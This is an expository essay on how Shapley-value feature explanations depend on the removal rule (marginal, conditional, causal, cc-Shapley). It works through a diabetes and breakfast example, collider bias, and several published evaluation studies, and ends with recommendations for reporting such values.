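Models often predict a cause from its effects, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that the three questions then have very different answers. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Her glucose level is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 if she has diabetes, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, regardless of breakfast. Breakfasts average 60 grams, with a standard deviation of 25.

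To diagnose the patient, subtract the effect of breakfast. The remainder, $G - 0.4C$, averages 85 without diabetes and 125 with it. If both groups were equally large, the two diagnoses would be equally likely at the midpoint, 105. Since diabetes is less common, the point of equal probability moves up to about 109.3, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y = 1 \mid G, C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.4\,(G - 0.4C - 109.3)}}.$$

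Suppose the glucose level is 130. After a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate, the remainder is 122 and the probability of diabetes is about 0.99. After one with 100 grams, the remainder is 90 and the probability is below 0.001, because the large breakfast explains the high glucose level.

We now use the formula as the model and explain its output for the patient who ate 100 grams. That output is about 0.15 below average.

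| Method | Credit to glucose | Credit to carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal removal | 0.08 | −0.23 |
| Conditional removal | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.04 | −0.19 |
| Asymmetric, breakfast first | −0.15 | 0 |
| do-Shapley values for the disease itself | 0 | 0 |

The first three methods all give carbohydrate a negative credit. Under marginal removal, this correctly describes the program, because the predicted probability of diabetes falls if a clerk raises the carbohydrate entry without changing the glucose entry. Someone who reads the credit as describing the disease will wrongly conclude that a sugary breakfast protects against diabetes.

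The causal Shapley value is harder to interpret. A real breakfast raises the glucose level by 0.4 for each gram, and the model subtracts exactly that amount, so on average the breakfast has no effect on the output. The −0.19 comes entirely from the order in which someone first sets the glucose level to 130 and then changes the breakfast. The breakfast can then no longer raise the glucose level, and the output falls from an average of 0.38 to almost zero. A causal Shapley value can therefore be far from zero even if changing the feature in the real world would not change the average prediction.

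The do-Shapley values are zero because neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes in this example. They are the correct answer to the third question but are no use to a doctor who wants to know which measurements reveal the disease.

Martin and Haufe trace the negative credit under conditional removal to collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, such as glucose here. Its causes may be independent in the whole population but become dependent among people with the same value of the collider. Carbohydrate eaten at breakfast does not predict diabetes on its own, but among patients with a glucose level of 130, those who ate less of it are much more likely to have diabetes. Carbohydrate is also a suppressor variable, a feature that helps a prediction mainly by removing noise from another feature.

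Whether the negative credit is a mistake depends on the question being asked. A doctor who knows only that the glucose level is 130 should put the probability of diabetes at 0.18, and after learning about the breakfast, she should lower it to almost zero. Conditional removal correctly describes this change in what she knows. But the negative credit can be misread as showing that the breakfast prevents diabetes, because a feature that really did prevent the disease would get the same negative number.

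### Observing one feature and setting the others

One way to avoid collider bias is to judge each feature alone, by how much it changes the expected outcome when nothing else is known. Carbohydrate then gets zero, as it should. But this misses features that matter only in combination, such as the two tosses in the exclusive-or case. (Martin and Haufe use the product of two inputs as their example, which works if the inputs are coded −1 and 1, but not with their coding of 0 and 1.)

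Their solution, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context"), treats the feature under study differently from the others. It observes that feature and sets the rest by hand:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(E\big[Y \mid x_i, do(x_S)\big] - E\big[Y \mid do(x_S)\big]\Big).$$

We judge carbohydrate in the context of glucose by supposing that someone fixes every patient's glucose level at 130. The level then no longer depends on breakfast or disease, so knowing what the patient ate doesn't help diagnose diabetes, and carbohydrate gets zero credit. We judge glucose in the context of carbohydrate by supposing that someone serves every patient the same breakfast. The glucose level then indicates the disease more clearly than before. Knowing what the patient ate still improves the diagnosis, but glucose gets the credit.

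Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero credit in every context if the causal graph has no open path between the feature and the outcome. A path through a collider is closed unless someone conditions on the collider or one of its effects. Setting a variable removes the arrows that point into it, which can close paths but never open them. A feature with no open path to the outcome therefore stays uninformative no matter which other variables someone sets.

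In the breakfast example, the patient's glucose gets a credit of −0.06 and her carbohydrate gets 0, which don't add up to −0.15. The value of a set of features depends on which feature is under study, so the formula doesn't come from a single value function, and cc-Shapley satisfies neither efficiency nor symmetry. Martin and Haufe accept this in order to remove the bias.

Asymmetric values also give carbohydrate zero here and keep the sum intact, but the credit they give a feature can depend on the direction of causation even when the feature is equally informative either way. Suppose $X$ affects $M$, and $M$ affects the outcome. $X$ comes first and gets credit for the information it gives about the outcome. If instead the outcome affects $M$, and $M$ affects $X$, then $M$ comes first, and $X$ adds nothing and gets zero credit. The cc-Shapley formula always includes a term for the feature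 alone, so it gives $X$ some credit in both cases.

Collider bias can also reverse the sign of a real cause's credit. In a second example, an artificial system that Martin and Haufe designed, a high body mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise blood sugar. Conditional removal gives a high BMI negative credit for predicting diabetes, because at a given blood sugar level, a high BMI partly explains the blood sugar and so makes diabetes less likely. The cc-Shapley credit is positive and equals the credit BMI would get as the only feature.

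They then generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and measured how strongly the first feature predicted the outcome by itself, with the second feature observed, and with the second feature set by hand. Where the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the result a lot and setting it changed almost nothing. The theory implies this, but the experiment is more informative because they didn't supply the causal graph and instead used an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM to recover it from the data. The systems suited that algorithm well because they were linear and had non-Gaussian noise and no hidden causes.

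The test on real data used measurements of eight proteins in cells, with a causal graph from earlier research. Martin and Haufe predicted the level of one protein, PKA, from the others. Taken alone, a high level of the protein PKC slightly raises the expected level of PKA. Conditional removal gave PKC mixed or even negative credits, while cc-Shapley kept the slight positive relation. The graph contains several colliders between the two proteins, which fits the collider explanation. But nobody knows the correct credits, and agreement with the one-feature result is weak evidence for a method meant to go beyond one feature at a time.

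### Where the causal graph comes from

All of these methods require causal knowledge that the data may not contain. The correlated pair is an extreme case, because if the two features are jointly normal, no algorithm can determine from their values alone whether $A$ causes $B$, $B$ causes $A$ or something else causes both. The causal credit to $B$ is 0.4 under one of these causal structures and 0 under the other two, and collecting more records won't reveal which is correct. Parafita and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to errors in the graph.

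Even with a correct graph, hidden common causes can make the effect of an intervention impossible to infer from the records. Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values can be inferred if no chain of hidden common causes links a feature to anything it directly affects. Witter and colleagues simplify the general check by proving that the effects of setting every combination of features can be inferred if and only if the effects of setting each feature alone can be. With 30 features, this reduces the number of checks from about a billion to 30.

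Other researchers learn the graph from the data and use it directly to compute the explanation. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the PC algorithm, which connects all the variables and then deletes the link between any two that are independent once certain others are known. The algorithm can also determine the direction of some of the remaining links. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each effect. Causal SHAP then computes credits with causal-graph removal, multiplies each one by the feature's share of the total causal effect, and rescales the results so that they add up correctly.

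The multiplication is hard to justify because causal-graph removal already accounts for the strength of each effect. Suppose an outcome is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the model has learned this exactly. If the two features are unrelated and both are one unit above average, marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values all give them credits of 3 and 1. The formula of Ng and colleagues gives 3.6 and 0.4, even if the algorithms have found the correct graph.

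### Whether the two removal rules hide causal assumptions

Rozenfeld argues that explanations computed without a causal graph still make causal assumptions. In his view, the marginal and conditional rules differ because they make opposite assumptions about the missing causal information. Marginal removal ignores any influence of one feature on another and keeps only the direct paths into the model, while conditional removal treats each correlation as an influence in both directions.

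His earlier averaging argument holds for asymmetric values. In the correlated pair, the average of (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 0) is (0.6, 0.4), the conditional result. The argument doesn't hold for the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, where the average of (0.6, 0.4) and (1, 0) is (0.8, 0.2). In the loan example, the average over the two directions is 27 points for the job and 13 for the home, halfway between the marginal and conditional credits. The average is always halfway when there are two features, because each direction uses the conditional value for the cause and the marginal value for the effect.

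Rozenfeld is right about anyone who uses either rule to answer the second question. An analyst who uses marginal removal to tell applicants how a new job would change their score assumes that jobs don't affect home ownership. If the analyst uses conditional removal instead, the assumption is that homes lead to jobs as much as jobs lead to homes. Marginal removal is no safer here, although Rozenfeld recommends it.

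His claim doesn't hold for people who are asking a different question. Marginal removal answers the first question, and conditional removal describes what someone would predict from partial knowledge, whichever of the three causal accounts is true.

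## Tests of which reading suits which purpose

If the two removal rules answer different questions, an analyst could choose between them by purpose. Chen and colleagues defended this view in 2020, in the paper that also contains the mortality experiment. They argued that a bank explaining a refusal should be "true to the model" and use marginal removal, because it wants credits that describe its own program. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease should be "true to the data" and use conditional removal. She cares little about any one model, since many may fit the data equally well. The paper supports each recommendation with an experiment.

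### The loan test and the gene test

The loan test used a logistic regression trained on LendingClub records to predict defaults. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value, once under each removal rule. Up to ten features were then replaced with their averages, one at a time in ranked order. A faster fall in the predicted log odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment) indicated a better explanation. By this measure, marginal removal gave far better explanations.

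Marginal credits could hardly have lost this comparison, because the benchmark is marginal removal itself, as in the linear experiments of Janzing and colleagues. In a logistic regression the log odds are a linear function of the features. If the credits explain the log odds, a feature's marginal credit, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, is exactly how far the log odds fall when the average replaces the feature's value. After $k$ replacements, the log odds have fallen by the sum of the first $k$ marginal credits on the list. No order can make this sum larger, for any $k$, than putting the largest marginal credits first.

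The test shows that conditional credits would be a poor guide for someone who can edit the entries in a file. But a rejected applicant has to change the real features. Nobody can set their age, which was one of the features, to the average, and changing one real feature may change others. The result also depends on the model being linear. Kumar and colleagues point out that the effect of changing one input is only one of the many contributions that a Shapley value averages. These contributions are all equal in a linear model but can differ widely in other models.

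The gene test used real measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's drug response as the sum of those 40 activity levels plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. They ranked the genes by average absolute credit under each removal rule. Both rules beat a random ranking, and conditional removal found more of the 40 genes by each position in the list.

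This is a fairer test, because the right answer comes from the simulation rather than from either rule. But it doesn't test what conditional removal measures. The 40 genes cause the response, while conditional removal credits any gene that carries information about the prediction. If an analyst had the true formula, the sum of the 40 genes, marginal removal would credit only those 40. Conditional removal would also credit any of the other 960 that correlate with them.

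Conditional removal did better because the Lasso had left out some of the right genes. In the correlated pair from earlier, suppose the response depends on $A$ but the Lasso keeps only $B$. If both features equal 1, marginal removal gives $A$ no credit, while conditional removal gives it 0.4, which ranks it above unrelated genes. If the Lasso correctly keeps $A$ instead, conditional removal still gives some credit to $B$, which only adds a false candidate.

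Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Elastic Net, a regression whose additional penalty spreads weight across correlated features. Marginal removal then found more of the true genes than it had with the Lasso, and they judged this approach about as effective as conditional removal. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. For linear models, then, the gene test gives a biologist little reason to choose conditional removal over a better-suited model. Chen and colleagues left nonlinear models to future work.

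### Eighty methods on three datasets

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues tested 80 explanation methods using only six ways of removing features. Four filled in absent features with fixed default values, uniform draws, separate draws for each feature, or joint draws, which is marginal removal. The fifth used a surrogate, a second model trained to reproduce the first model's outputs from incomplete records, which approximates conditional removal. The sixth, used for one dataset, trained a separate model on every set of features. They combined each removal method with five ways of summarizing a feature's influence, including the Shapley value.

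The first dataset was a census table with 12 features, which the model used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Across 256 people, joint and separate draws gave nearly identical explanations, and the surrogate's were fairly similar. Covert and colleagues suggest that the features depended only weakly on each other or that the model didn't pick up the dependence. On average, the surrogate came closest to the separately trained models, though it occasionally made large errors. The researchers chose those models as a stand-in for conditional removal, so the comparison measures how well each rule approximates conditional removal and can't show that conditional removal is the right choice.

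The second dataset, MNIST, consists of images of handwritten digits, and the explanations divided a neural network's loss among the pixels. Two scores measured the quality of the explanations. The deletion score is the average loss as pixels are removed, starting with those given the most credit, so higher is better. The insertion score is the average loss when the pixels with the least credit are removed first, so lower is better. To compute the scores, Covert and colleagues removed pixels in three ways: setting them to zero, using the surrogate, and using a new model trained on images with missing pixels. These are the average scores over 100 digits for explanations based on Shapley values.

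| Score, and how the test removed pixels | Credits from zeros | Credits from marginal removal | Credits from the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, zeros | 10.29 | 6.80 | 4.44 |
| Deletion, surrogate | 0.47 | 1.45 | 3.15 |
| Deletion, new model | 0.69 | 1.78 | 3.73 |
| Insertion, zeros | 0.134 | 0.125 | 0.347 |
| Insertion, surrogate | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Insertion, new model | 0.054 | 0.023 | 0.015 |

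The surrogate's credits come last on both scores when the test sets pixels to zero, but first when the test uses the surrogate. None of the three tests fills in pixels from other images, which would have given marginal removal the same advantage.

The test with the new model also favors conditional removal, even though no explanation method used that model, because the best any model can do with an incomplete image is to predict from the conditional probabilities. Covert and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that the test measures the information in the pixels rather than faithfulness to the original network.

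Replacing pixels with zeros also has a weakness. The gap at the top of a handwritten 4 distinguishes it from a 9, but the pixels in the gap are already zero, so replacing them changes nothing and they get no credit.

The third dataset covered 510 breast cancer patients, 100 randomly chosen genes and the molecular subtype of each tumor. The test was to train new models on the top-ranked gene, the top two, and so on up to 20, and average their losses. Shapley values from the surrogate did best overall, although most methods ranked ESR1 first. Retraining is a sensible test for a hospital that wants to diagnose the subtype from a few genes, but it reveals little about how the original model used its inputs.

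### Tests that presuppose their answer

A small example shows that the choice of test can completely determine which reading does better. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $x_3 = x_1 + x_2$. The model returns $x_1 + x_2$ and ignores $x_3$, so its output for the record (1, 1, 2) is 2.

| | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Credits to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1, 1 and 0 | 0.5, 0.5 and 1 |
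| Feature with the most credit | $x_1$ or $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
| Output after setting that feature to its average | 1 | 2 |
| Variance of the output that a new model explains from that feature alone | 50% | 100% |

Marginal removal scores better if the test sets features by hand, because changing $x_3$ has no effect. If the test instead trains a new model on the top feature, conditional removal scores better, because $x_3$ alone is enough to predict the output exactly. Both tests work as intended, but the first measures the effect of editing a feature and the second measures how much the feature reveals about the output, so neither can show which of these an explanation should describe.

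The same problem affects tests of image explanations. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examines pixel flipping, a test that masks pixels in order of the credit an explanation gives them and on which many later tests are based. The paper attributes the test's flaws to the assumption that input features can vary separately. Marginal removal also varies the absent features independently of the known ones.

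Retraining avoids the strange half-masked images that this assumption creates, but the shape of the removed region can leak information to the retrained model. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels that form a digit, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of the digit, and a retrained model can identify the digit from the hole. The accuracy stays high, which makes a good explanation look bad. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that such leaks strongly affect the results, and that different tests rank explanation methods in conflicting orders. Their own test, ROAD, reduces the leak without retraining and makes the rankings more consistent, although tests that agree can still favor the same removal rule.

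A benchmark can avoid depending on a removal rule by using a model whose behavior is known in advance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes such a test for text classifiers. Researchers plant artificial clues in the training texts, confirm that the model relies on them, and check whether an explanation ranks them near the top. The test still assumes that explanations should identify what the model relies on. If a planted word always appeared with another word that the model ignored, conditional removal would lose points for crediting the second word.

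### A test with human analysts

Another test is whether explanations help people make decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, the 2026 study that found separate draws to be the clearest version, tested this with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. They reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. For each case they saw the data and the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest credits, computed with one of eight versions of Shapley values, but they didn't know which. They decided whether the case was risky, stated their confidence, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

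Compared with no explanation, conditional explanations raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58% but barely changed the odds of a correct decision (odds ratio 0.99). Marginal explanations raised the odds of higher confidence by 11% and lowered the odds of a correct decision by 24%, but neither change was statistically significant. No version reliably improved accuracy. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without making better decisions.

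The finding on confidence is fairly solid, but the finding on accuracy is imprecise. Given the standard error, conditional explanations could have done anything from lowering the odds of a correct decision by about a third to raising them by more than 40%. The study also compared each version with no explanation, which does not directly test conditional against marginal removal.

To save time, the study estimated the credits with a neural network. The network's top feature matched that of a slower, more accurate calculation 80% of the time for marginal removal but only 63% of the time for conditional removal. Some of the difference the study found between marginal and conditional removal may therefore come from estimation errors.

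The usual metrics would not have predicted the difference in confidence. Both rules had a deletion score of 0.16, and their insertion scores were nearly the same, at 0.75 for marginal removal and 0.77 for conditional removal. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features went with lower confidence, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to use. The study gives no sign that information about the data helped participants, even though their task was to judge the cases rather than describe the model.

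### A choice or a dilemma

Kumar and colleagues called the choice between the two rules a "catch-22", because one relies on off-distribution inputs and the other on a second model of how the features are related. Four months later, Chen and colleagues replied that neither rule is critically flawed in the right context, and they recommended choosing between them by purpose.

The reply is right about which quantity to compute, but choosing a purpose doesn't remove the problems with computing it. A bank that explains a complicated model to an applicant still has to run the model on implausible applicants. In the gene test, the conditional calculation took hours even after Chen and colleagues assumed that gene activity follows a normal distribution.

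Some problems remain under both rules. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features with averages of zero. For three features and the record (10, 1, 1), the output is 10, and both rules give each feature a credit of 3.33. The average output is zero until all three values are known, so in each ordering the last feature gets all the credit. Equal credit is defensible, since setting any one feature to zero would bring the output to zero. But the credits don't show that one value is ten times as large as the others.

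Choosing a reading by purpose also requires users to know what the credits mean. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

Using explanations to learn about the data causes the most trouble. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business research and finds that papers often use explanations of a model to make claims about the direction and strength of variables in the data. It argues that this fails for structural reasons, because even a model that predicts very well represents only one of many hypotheses that fit the data, and another model might give a different explanation.

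Conditional removal avoids part of this problem, because models that agree on every real record get the same conditional credits. Yet, as in the diabetes example, these credits don't show the direction of an effect. "True to the data" can mean finding features that carry information about the outcome or finding features that influence it. Conditional removal suits the first aim if the model is accurate. The second requires causal knowledge, which neither rule supplies.

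### Naming the value function

Readers can't tell from the words "Shapley value" which rule an author used. In February 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues described the marginal version as dominant in recent work, while Olsen and Christensen wrote that the conditional version had "become standard". According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, anyone who reports a feature's Shapley value without naming the value function has reported "an underdetermined quantity". It proposes a checklist of ten things that authors should state:

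- About the question: the model and the output they explain, what counts as a feature, and the baseline or reference population.
- About the method: the value function, how they sampled the sets of features, which axioms the credits satisfy, and how large the sampling error is.
- About the evidence: a sanity check, such as whether the credits change when random numbers replace the model's weights, a score for faithfulness or stability, and the known ways in which the method can fail.

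In the loan example, the job's credit ranged from 12 to 60 points, depending on the removal rule and the reference population. The item on what counts as a feature matters most for conditional removal, where adding even an exact copy of a feature changes the credits.

For tabular data, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting marginal values from SHAP's tree method by default, and discussing conditional values when the correlation between features is structural, for example when one column is a function of another. Marginal removal creates impossible inputs in such cases, so authors should report the conditional values alongside the marginal ones, not just discuss them. They should also state how their faithfulness score removes features, because that choice alone reversed the ranking on the handwritten digits.
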